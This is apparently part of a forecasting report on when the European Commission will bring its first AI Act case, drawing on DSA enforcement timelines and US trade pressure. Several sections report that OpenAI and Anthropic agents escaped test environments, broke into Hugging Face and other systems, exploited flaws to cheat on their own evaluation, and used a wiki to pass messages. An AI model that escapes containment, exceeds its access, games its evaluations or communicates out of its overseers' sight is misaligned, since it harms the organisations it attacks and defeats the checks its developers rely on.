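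Trump's notice did not mean immediate tariffs, since an investigation would take months (TTNews, *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*). On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). But it based the proposal on excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules (USTR, 2026). Officials in Brussels have some reason to discount threats about digital fines, but they can't dismiss them, because Trump has imposed tariffs on the EU for other reasons.

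Other measures target people and companies directly. In February 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed large technology companies for their communications with foreign governments about content moderation. On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA. The other four lead groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The US government has since backed Musk's court challenge to the fine on X.

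American officials have said much less about the AI Act. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI at a Paris summit in February 2025, and two months later the US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the finished Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after its deadline, but disputes over the drafting could explain the delay as well as American pressure could. When the EU later postponed other parts of the Act, it kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on AI models, which affect American companies most. This is fairly good evidence that American pressure has not determined the timetable so far.

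### The American case and the Commission's reply

The censorship argument is that platforms usually apply one set of rules worldwide, so if the Commission makes a company remove or demote certain posts, Americans may stop seeing them too. The committee's Republican majority made this argument in a July 2025 report. The argument is plausible for the DSA's duties on disinformation, because someone has to judge which speech is harmful.

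The charge of censorship fits the X fine badly. The day before the decision, Vance accused the EU of "attacking American companies over garbage" and of punishing X for refusing to censor. Virkkunen replied that the decision had "nothing to do with censorship", according to The Irish Times' *EU fines Elon Musk's X €120m for transparency violations* (2025). The Commission fined X for a misleading badge, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, and none of these findings required X to delete a post. Vance's objection is much closer to the part of the X case about illegal content and manipulation, on which the Commission has issued no findings in nearly three years.

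The other complaint is discrimination. After the Google fine of July 2026, Greer accused the EU of targeting the most competitive American companies, and contrasted this with a large state-backed loan to Airbus (USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026)). In December 2025, he had argued that that year's trade agreement contained language against discriminating against American digital companies, as Bloomberg's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) reported. A size threshold can apply mostly to foreign companies without mentioning nationality. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, directs its argument at the DMA, under which the Commission has fined Apple, Meta and Google.

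Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that the rules apply "equally and fairly to all companies operating in the EU", according to LexisNexis. At another briefing, a Commission spokesperson said Virkkunen would defend the EU's "independent and sovereign right to legislate". Regnier also contrasted X with TikTok, which had avoided a fine by offering concessions, and said the Commission settles with companies that engage constructively (Michigan Public, 2025).

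The DSA record supports the Commission better now than it did when Greer complained in December 2025. At that time, X was the only company the Commission had fined under the DSA. It has since fined Temu and AliExpress, so Chinese-owned companies account for €750 million of the €870 million in fines, or 86%. The designated services also include European ones such as Zalando and Booking.com. Peers adds that the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's claim that the special rules for very large platforms breach the right to equal treatment. The court reasoned that larger companies present bigger risks. Amazon has appealed.

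The Commission will find it harder to give the same answer about the AI Act. If it fines an American company first, years may pass before it can cite a fine on a European or Chinese developer.

### Did trade talks delay the X fine?

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission had stalled its decision on X while it tried to conclude trade talks with the United States, and would miss its target of finishing before the summer recess (*Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk's X amid US trade talks*, carried by The Irish Times, 2025). The Commission replied that its enforcement was independent of the negotiations.

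Windwehr (2025), in *Enforcement of EU's Tech Laws Should Not Be Traded Away*, saw the report as confirming a danger experts had warned about since Trump returned to office. She recalled that during the 2024 campaign Vance had suggested the US might withdraw support for NATO if the EU tried to regulate X.

Other reporting suggests that ordinary procedure slowed the X case. Newman (2025), in *EU's X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics*, acknowledged that the Commission had become sensitive about how it communicated its enforcement, but disputed the general view that it was holding back to appease Trump. heise online's *To avoid upsetting Trump* relayed the Financial Times account but also mentioned that X had filed hundreds of objections. Officials expecting a court challenge would want to handle those objections carefully.

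The dates fit both explanations. Of the 511 days between the preliminary findings and the fine, 192 passed before Trump took office, so his administration can't be responsible for the whole wait. The fine came 131 days after the EU and the US reached their trade deal on 27 July 2025. If the talks had been the only obstacle, the Commission could have acted in the early autumn. It may have waited because the threats continued. At a Commission briefing in August, a journalist asked about Trump's latest threat, of extra tariffs and limits on chip exports. But the Commission may equally have needed the time to finish its work.

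Even if the Financial Times was entirely right, the delay was only 127 days, since a decision at the end of July 2025 would have come on day 591 instead of day 718. With that one change, the Kaplan–Meier median for a first binding outcome falls from 718 days to 655. The DSA base rate may therefore already include about two months of political delay, and adding a full allowance for American pressure would count some of that delay twice.

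### What the Commission did after each threat

The table sets some of the American measures beside a step that the Commission took soon afterwards.

| US measure | Later Commission step | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Section 301 threat, 5 September 2025 | Findings against Meta, 24 October 2025 | 49 |
| Vance's attack on the expected fine, 4 December 2025 | X fine, 5 December 2025 | 1 |
| Visa bans, 23 December 2025 | Grok case opened, 26 January 2026 | 34 |
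| Section 301 notice, 24 July 2026 | First AI Act requests for information, 24 August 2026 (1 September according to Mills) | 31 (or 39) |
| Tariff proposal, 25 November 2026 | Settlement with Meta, 30 November 2026 | 5 |

The threats did not stop the work. In July 2026 Greer said that real dialogue was possible only during a "ceasefire". *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026) reports that the Commission welcomed talks but insisted on its regulatory "autonomy". The AI Office sent its first requests within six weeks.

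But a regulator with this many open matters will take some step within a few weeks of almost any date. Only one of the five steps was a fine. Requests for information, new proceedings and preliminary findings carry less political risk for the Commission because they take no money from anyone, and Meta agreed to its settlement. The Commission could have kept up this activity while postponing the decisions most likely to provoke retaliation. It has fined no American company under the DSA since it fined X, although it fined Google under the DMA when US lawmakers were already demanding a trade investigation.

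Some evidence suggests that the Commission hesitated to open cases. It opened no DSA case against an American company between 16 May 2024 and 26 January 2026, a gap of 620 days. In the first year of Trump's second term it opened four cases, all against pornography sites owned outside the United States. The gap ended with the Grok investigation, which followed a scandal that would have been very hard to ignore. Two months later the Commission opened the Snapchat case without a comparable scandal.

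### American and Chinese-owned companies

The Commission has opened six cases against Chinese-owned companies (three against TikTok, and one each against Temu, AliExpress and Shein) and five against American ones (two each against X and Meta, and one against Snapchat). Shein has its headquarters in Singapore, but Peers counts it as Chinese. The table shows Kaplan–Meier estimates for each group.

| | Chinese-owned | American |
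|---|---|---|
| Median time to preliminary findings | 461 days | 542 days |
| Median time to first binding outcome | 574 days | 944 days |
| Chance of a binding outcome by day 718 | 79% | 33% |

The gap is under three months at the first stage and about a year by the binding outcome, which is roughly what we would expect if pressure mattered most when the Commission was about to impose something. The waits after preliminary findings also fit this explanation. Meta waited 402 days for its settlement, compared with 204 for TikTok's first settlement. X waited 511 days for its fine, compared with 304 for Temu and 397 for AliExpress.

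Even if nationality made no difference, American companies would have the two longest of these five waits one time in ten. The waits for AliExpress and Meta differed by only five days, so a slightly later meeting could have broken the pattern. The American median of 944 days also depends on a single settlement.

A bigger problem is that the owner's nationality overlaps with the type of service. Both fines on Chinese-owned companies concerned illegal products on marketplaces, and the Commission has never opened a case against an American marketplace. Temu's case may have been quick because its owner is Chinese, or because anyone can buy a product, such as a charger, and test it. To separate these explanations, we would need a case about dangerous goods on Amazon, or one in which a Chinese-owned social network contested transparency charges and was fined.

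Comparing only social networks doesn't solve this. All the Chinese-owned cases in that group are TikTok's, so the comparison would partly measure how one company deals with regulators. TikTok's cases also range from 105 days for TikTok Lite to more than 719 for the election case. Among the Chinese-owned marketplaces, AliExpress's case took 284 days longer than Temu's to reach a fine, a larger gap than between either case and X's.

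The two most closely matched cases in the record show no difference. The Commission issued its findings on researchers' access against TikTok and Meta on the same day, and 408 days later it had not decided either case.

### Why AI may be different

Retaliation could hurt Europe's own AI industry. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative listed European companies that might face restrictions, including the model developer Mistral AI. Limits on chip exports would affect every European developer that needs American hardware. The Commission would have to weigh this harm against the benefits of fining a company such as Google or OpenAI.

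The most capable models also matter to American national security. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is useful to intelligence agencies, so an order to give foreign officials its weights would probably alarm Washington far more than an order to improve an advertising archive. That alarm is a reason to expect delay in cases that depend on testing, but the 200 days already added to those cases include time for disputes over access.

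Other differences make an AI Act case easier to defend. A case about a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks has little to do with political speech, so the censorship argument would be weak. For example, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their own evaluation. Hugging Face is based in New York, so to oppose a case over this incident, the US government would have to object to European officials investigating an attack on an American company.

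Some American politicians want the US government to have similar powers. On 24 September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At the maximum rate, a violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million. Both senators are Democrats, so the bill is weak evidence about the Trump administration's views. The administration could also support safety rules at home and still object when foreign regulators enforce theirs. But if Congress passed something like this bill, it would be harder to describe the AI Act's duties as an attack on American companies.

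### The adjustment for political pressure

US pressure probably has little effect on whether the Commission opens a case after a serious public incident. The Commission opened the Grok case soon after the visa bans, and Stanciuc reported on 6 December 2026 that it could open cases about escaped AI agents in December or January, close to the deadline for comments on the 15% tariff. A case without such an incident, such as one about a weak copyright policy, would be easier to postpone. For these cases, a forecaster could lower the chance that one will have opened by a given date by another tenth, for example from 45% to about 40%.

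The time from opening to preliminary findings needs no adjustment. The American cases were only slightly slower at that stage, and X received its findings sooner than any other company.

The time from findings to a binding outcome probably needs an adjustment for American pressure. If the Financial Times was right, that pressure delayed the X fine by about 127 days, of which the DSA median already includes about 63. That leaves 64 days to add for a group of cases involving almost entirely American companies. The political and procedural explanations for the delay seem about equally credible, so it is reasonable to add half of the 64 days, rounded to 30.

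| Breach | Preliminary findings | First binding outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refused information or missing document | Day 206 | Day 503, about 16½ months |
| Late incident report | Day 306 | Day 603, about 20 months |
| Poor risk assessment, proved from documents | Day 406 | Day 703, about 23 months |
| Weak safeguards, proved by testing | Day 606 | Day 903, about 30 months |

The forecast's split between commitments and fines can stay the same, because US pressure could shift it in either direction. The Commission has a reason to prefer commitments, which are harder to portray as taking money from American companies. But a company that expects the US government to support it has less reason to offer commitments, and X fought its case to the end.

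US pressure may affect the size of a fine more than its timing. Verfassungsblog (2025) relayed a report that the Commission was considering the risk of antagonising Trump when setting fines under the DSA. X then received the smallest of the three DSA fines, though it is a much smaller business than the owners of Temu and AliExpress. The Commission might even issue a modest fine sooner if officials thought the US government would tolerate it.

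American pressure has perhaps a two in three chance of lengthening the first AI Act case at all, and the 30-day adjustment could easily be wrong. The true figure could be zero, if procedure explains the delay in the X case, or more than 200 days, if cases against American companies have taken longer mainly for political reasons. The pending decisions on researchers' access should help settle this. If the Commission decides TikTok's case months before Meta's, the adjustment should rise to around 100 days. If it decides both together, 30 days is probably too much.

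## The first AI Act inquiries and a dated forecast

By 6 December 2026, the AI Office had questioned more than 30 companies but had opened no formal cases. Its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic has gone furthest and, according to press reports, could become the first formal case within weeks.

### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before then as "very cooperative". The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said they had two strands, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency.

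In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission's safety questions covered how developers stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

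A case about a missing summary could reach preliminary findings in about seven months, unless the provider ends it by publishing the summary. The Office also seems to be giving companies a second chance to answer its requests. Article 101 would allow a fine for ignoring the first request, but Euractiv reports that the Commission can send another, and that companies risk a fine after that. This resembles the DSA's two kinds of request and makes a very early fine less likely.

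### When OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left a testing environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to both companies by 31 July.

Sources disagree about when those talks led to formal requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) mentions the two companies together with the 30 or more August recipients, which suggests that both also received requests that month. Stanciuc, relaying Bloomberg, says they received them in October.

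The Commission is more likely to have sent the requests about the incidents in October. Virkkunen said in August that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, and Cornelißen relays a report that the requests went mainly to companies outside the informal talks. OpenAI and Anthropic were part of those talks. In September the Commission would not say whether either company had received a request. Virkkunen first named them as recipients in an interview that dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October, and added that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

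The forecast therefore uses 9 October as the latest date the two companies could have received their requests. They may also have received the general questions in August, which would make the starting date 46 days earlier.

By 24 November the Commission had asked both companies for more details. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response.

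On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. As of 6 December, it had not opened them.

### Incidents that OpenAI may not have reported

A case could also cover late or missing incident reports. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. In May, its agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in an incident that independent researchers made public. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

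The facts about the Austrian wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board are less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission's confirmation that OpenAI had filed a report, but Euractiv later listed the wiki among the incidents OpenAI had not reported. Perhaps OpenAI filed only after the story became public. The incident happened in the spring, so even a report filed in early September could be late.

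The law requires reports only of "serious" incidents and doesn't clearly define how serious they must be. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. The Commission would have to define "serious" before it could find a breach, so this part of a case would be harder than comparing two dates.

### Does the Act cover testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the inquiries the first test of the law, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports the legal argument on each side.

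Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test, and it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service.

An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the law during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

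Scannell's argument is stronger, because a company places a model on the market by offering it to customers, and no one offered Hugging Face anything. The virus comparison explains why Europe would want to regulate an escape, but it doesn't show that the law does.

The Commission has at least two other ways to make its case. It could argue that a company failed to assess the risks of its own internal research, a possibility that Stanciuc says Bloomberg's sources raised. It could also rely on its 2025 guidelines on what counts as one model. Under these, if the escaped model came from the same pre-training run as one that Europeans were already using, the test arguably took place after the model reached the market.

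OpenAI may also have weakened its position by reporting the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, though companies sometimes file reports out of caution without accepting that they are required to. The case against Anthropic looks harder to make. Its model entered the systems of three organisations, but in November the Commission was still asking where the EU had been affected.

Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). But The New York Times found that the break-in fell into a murky area for enforcement, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

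The dispute could lengthen a case at several points. Before issuing findings, officials would have to establish which models were on sale and when, and what damage the escapes did in the EU. A company could ask the General Court to suspend a demand for documents or access. After the findings, the Commission's lawyers would want to be sure that the AI Act applied, because otherwise the first decision under it could fail.

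A reasonable allowance is 30 days before the preliminary findings and another 30 between the findings and a binding outcome. It should not be much larger, because the base rate from DSA cases already includes some delay from disputes about whether the law applied, such as X.AI Holdings' claim that the Commission never designated it. The actual delay could be zero if the Commission builds its case on unreported incidents and models already on sale, or six months or more if a court suspends part of the investigation.

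### How the pace compares with the DSA

| Interval | DSA | AI Act, up to 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of enforcement to the first request | 48 days (X) | 22 days |
| From the start of enforcement to the first case | 115 days (X) | At least 126 days |
| From a company's first request to its first case | 67 days (X), 123 (TikTok), 125 (Temu), 129 (AliExpress), 194 (Meta) | At least 58 days for OpenAI and Anthropic |

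If the Commission opens a case on 15 December, that will be 67 days after 9 October, the same interval as for X. If it opens one on 31 January, that will be after 114 days, slightly sooner than for TikTok. Either would be quick by DSA standards, since half the companies that received a request under the DSA had gone at least 1,007 days without a case.

The comparison makes the AI Office look faster than it is, because the office had spent at least 70 days talking to both companies before 9 October. Counting from 31 July, an opening on 15 December would come after 137 days. When the Commission had a specific problem to investigate at TikTok, it twice opened a case within 18 days of a request. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said in the autumn that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk.

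### Dates from the DSA record alone

Suppose the Commission opens a case on 15 December 2026 and it proceeds at the speed of earlier DSA cases.

| Event | DSA timing | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Quick commitments, as in the TikTok Lite case | Day 105 | 30 March 2027 |
| Preliminary findings, at the median | Day 451 | 10 March 2028 |
| Fine, as fast as Temu's | Day 574 | 11 July 2028 |
| Fine, as fast as X's | Day 718 | 2 December 2028 |
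| Fine, as fast as AliExpress's | Day 858 | 21 April 2029 |

Day 718 is also the DSA median for a first binding outcome of any kind. The date in the first row is very unlikely, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't withdraw a past incident the way TikTok withdrew its rewards programme. They would have to promise better containment and testing, and the Commission would need time to decide whether the promises were good enough.

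### Applying the adjustments

The next table adjusts the DSA medians for a case about the escaped agents.

| Adjustment | Preliminary findings | First binding outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DSA median | Day 451 | Day 718 |
| Fewer firms: 45 days less | Day 406 | Day 673 |
| Type of evidence: 33 days less | Day 373 | Day 640 |
| American pressure: 30 days more, after the findings | Day 373 | Day 670 |
| Research exemption: 30 days more before the findings and 30 after | Day 403 | Day 730 |
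| Date if the case opens on 15 December 2026 | 22 January 2028 | 14 December 2028 |

The adjustment for evidence depends on which suspicion the Commission can prove first. A case about late incident reports should reach findings 100 days sooner than one about poor risk assessment. The Commission might investigate both. There is perhaps a one in three chance that it will finish the reporting question first, so the estimate is shortened by about 33 days.

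The table leaves out the 200 days set aside for cases that depend on testing a model. The companies have already admitted that the agents got out, so officials can focus on what each company knew, what precautions it took and what it did afterwards. Officials can find most of that in documents and logs.

The early rounds of questions and the companies' frequent model releases don't justify changing the forecast further, because the DSA figures already reflect early requests and changing services.

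The 30-day allowance for American pressure could be too large in this case. Axios reported that the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its own legal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny. The US government will find it harder to object to European questions about incidents that one of its own agencies is investigating. The Democrats also won both chambers of Congress in November, and Uuk cites a Financial Times report that EU officials hope this has weakened Trump's position. But the president can still impose tariffs, so the forecast still includes the 30 days.

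The adjustments almost cancel out. They put the forecast for preliminary findings about seven weeks earlier than the DSA median implies, and the forecast for a binding outcome 12 days later than the median implies. Because each adjustment is so uncertain, the unadjusted dates would have been nearly as useful.

### When a case will open

Bloomberg's report forecasts only the opening of a case. The forecast is plausible because it comes from people familiar with the matter and opening a case requires only a suspicion. But the opening could come later than reported, because the Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies, the Christmas break is close, and officials' expectations about DSA cases repeatedly proved too optimistic. Comments on the proposed American tariff are due by 5 January, which gives the Commission another reason to wait.

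A reasonable estimate is a 25% chance that the Commission opens a case by the end of 2026, 60% by 31 January 2027, 80% by the end of June 2027 and 90% by the end of 2027. These figures cover any case against any provider, including a copyright case, but a case about the escaped agents is by far the most likely.

They leave out the general reductions for the AI Office's preference for dialogue and for American pressure on ordinary cases, because including them would count the same facts twice. The dialogue with OpenAI and Anthropic has already led to formal requests, and Bloomberg's sources presumably knew about the pressure.

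### Probabilities for 2027 to 2029

The percentages in this part are original estimates made on 6 December 2026. They combine the chance that a case opens in each period with the chance that it then reaches each stage.

| When the first case opens | Chance | Findings by end of 2027 | Findings by end of 2028 | Findings by end of 2029 | Binding outcome by end of 2027 | Binding outcome by end of 2028 | Binding outcome by end of 2029 |
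|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 January 2027 | 60% | 40% | 80% | 90% | 5% | 45% | 80% |
| February to June 2027 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 85% | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| July to December 2027 | 10% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Later or never | 10% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Weighted total | | 26% | 68% | 82% | 4% | 34% | 69% |

Each total is the sum of the figures in its column, each multiplied by the chance in its row. The chance of findings by the end of 2027, for example, is 0.6 × 40% plus 0.2 × 10%, or 26%.

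The first row matters most. A case opened in mid-January 2027 would be 350 days old at the end of that year. The DSA record gives a 49% chance of findings within a year, or 31% if the four pornography sites count as one case. The midpoint is 40%. Subtracting seven weeks from the DSA times to match the adjusted median changes neither figure, because no DSA case received its first findings between days 303 and 451.

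The same case would be 716 days old at the end of 2028, two weeks short of the adjusted median for a binding outcome, so its chance of reaching one by then is slightly below half. At the end of 2029 it would be 1,081 days old, and only one DSA case has lasted longer. Six of the eight DSA cases opened by the end of 2024 have produced a binding outcome. The 80% estimate assumes that a few more would do so with extra time.

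The chances of findings by the end of 2028 are about ten percentage points lower than the DSA record alone would suggest, because a case could settle or close without findings. The research exemption makes it more likely than usual that the Commission will drop a case.

The next table gives the full forecast in rounded figures.

| Event | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
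| Commission opens a formal AI Act case against a model provider | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Preliminary findings | 25% | 70% | 80% |
| First binding outcome in a case | 4% | 35% | 70% |
| Any fine under the AI Act's model rules | 2% | 15% | 35% |
| Binding commitments without a case | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Interim measures against a model | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Commission publicly links a change in a provider's safety practices to its inquiries | 30% | 50% | 65% |

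The first preliminary findings are therefore most likely around the middle of 2028, and the first binding outcome in the spring of 2029. Both dates are later than those for a case opened on 15 December because they allow for a later opening.

Fines are less likely than binding outcomes because there is an estimated 60% chance that the first outcome in a systemic-risk case will be commitments. The probability of a fine by the end of 2029 includes a few percentage points for a fine that follows commitments on another part of the same case, as happened to AliExpress.

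Some conduct has already changed. In September OpenAI announced a new internal procedure for reporting incidents faster, and the leaders of several large developers agreed to do more on safety. Critics inside and outside the companies were also pressing for this, so the Commission was not the only source of pressure. The last row of the table therefore counts a change only if the Commission itself attributes it to its own action, though the Commission has an interest in doing so.

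### Faster routes

The Commission could fine a company for a misleading answer sooner than for poor safety work, if officials find something that contradicts the answer. They have asked both companies how many incidents there were, and outsiders have already uncovered one that OpenAI had not formally reported. If a company left another incident out of its reply and it came to light, the Commission would have a simple case.

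Even a simple case about withheld information is estimated to take 503 days to reach a binding outcome, and Apple's case under the Digital Markets Act took 394 days. A case opened in January 2027 would have to be faster than both to end that year, so the chance of any fine by the end of 2027 is only 2%.

The Commission could order interim measures at any time, even before it opens a case. Regnier said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". But each precaution the companies add makes urgency harder to prove, as in the Grok case. The Commission would need a new incident, almost certainly one that harmed people or organisations in Europe.

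Binding commitments without a case would let the companies avoid a finding that they broke the law, and let the Commission avoid a court ruling on the research exemption. But if Bloomberg is right, officials have chosen to open cases. They could still accept commitments soon afterwards, which would count as an outcome in a case.

### What should change the forecast

The table lists events that should change the estimates and suggests by how much.

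| Event | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| The Commission opens a case by 31 January 2027 | Findings by the end of 2027 rise to 40%, and a binding outcome by the end of 2028 to 45% |
| No case by 31 January 2027 | Those two chances fall to 5% and about 18% |
| The opening decision covers only late incident reports | Findings on day 306 and a binding outcome on day 603 |
| The opening decision covers only missing documents | Findings on day 206 and a binding outcome on day 503 |
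| The whole case comes to depend on testing a model | Add 200 days to both stages |
| The General Court suspends a request or an evaluation | Add about 180 days to the current stage |
| The General Court rules for X.AI Holdings on access to the file | Add 60 days after the findings |
| The Commission decides TikTok's case on researchers' access months before Meta's | Add 70 days after the findings |
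| The AI Office has more than five cases open | Add 45 days before the findings |
| A company publicly offers commitments | Raise the chance of a binding outcome within six months to 40% |

The figures for a missed January deadline come from removing the first row of the earlier calculation and rescaling the rest. The 180 and 60 days are guesses, because no court has done either of these things in a comparable case.

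The scientific panel could also speed up the opening of a case by issuing a formal alert about a model. An alert needs only a simple majority of the panel's members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and how hard new models are to monitor. If the panel issues an alert before any case has opened, the chance of an opening within three months should rise by about ten percentage points. It should rise by less if the alert concerns the incidents already under investigation, because the Commission knows about those.

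More statements by Virkkunen that the Commission is ready to act should change nothing, since she made several in the autumn.

### Scoring the forecast

For this forecast, a case opens on the day the Commission adopts the decision to open it. Neither a request for information nor a structured dialogue counts as an opening. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day, the first findings or binding outcome in either case counts. A fine counts even if a court later annuls it. A case the Commission drops counts as having no binding outcome.

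The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, works well for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The forecast of a 35% chance of a binding outcome by the end of 2028 would score 0.12 if there is none and 0.42 if there is one.

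The forecast's adjustments should be tested separately against an obvious alternative, the unadjusted DSA figures. If a case opens on 15 December 2026, the DSA record gives a 49% chance of findings by the end of 2027 and a 58% chance of a binding outcome by the end of 2028. The forecast gives 40% and 45%. If neither event happens in time, the forecast scores an average of 0.18 and the unadjusted figures 0.29, where lower is better. If both happen in time, the forecast scores 0.33 and the unadjusted figures 0.22, and a forecaster should then start from the unadjusted figures when forecasting the next AI Act case.
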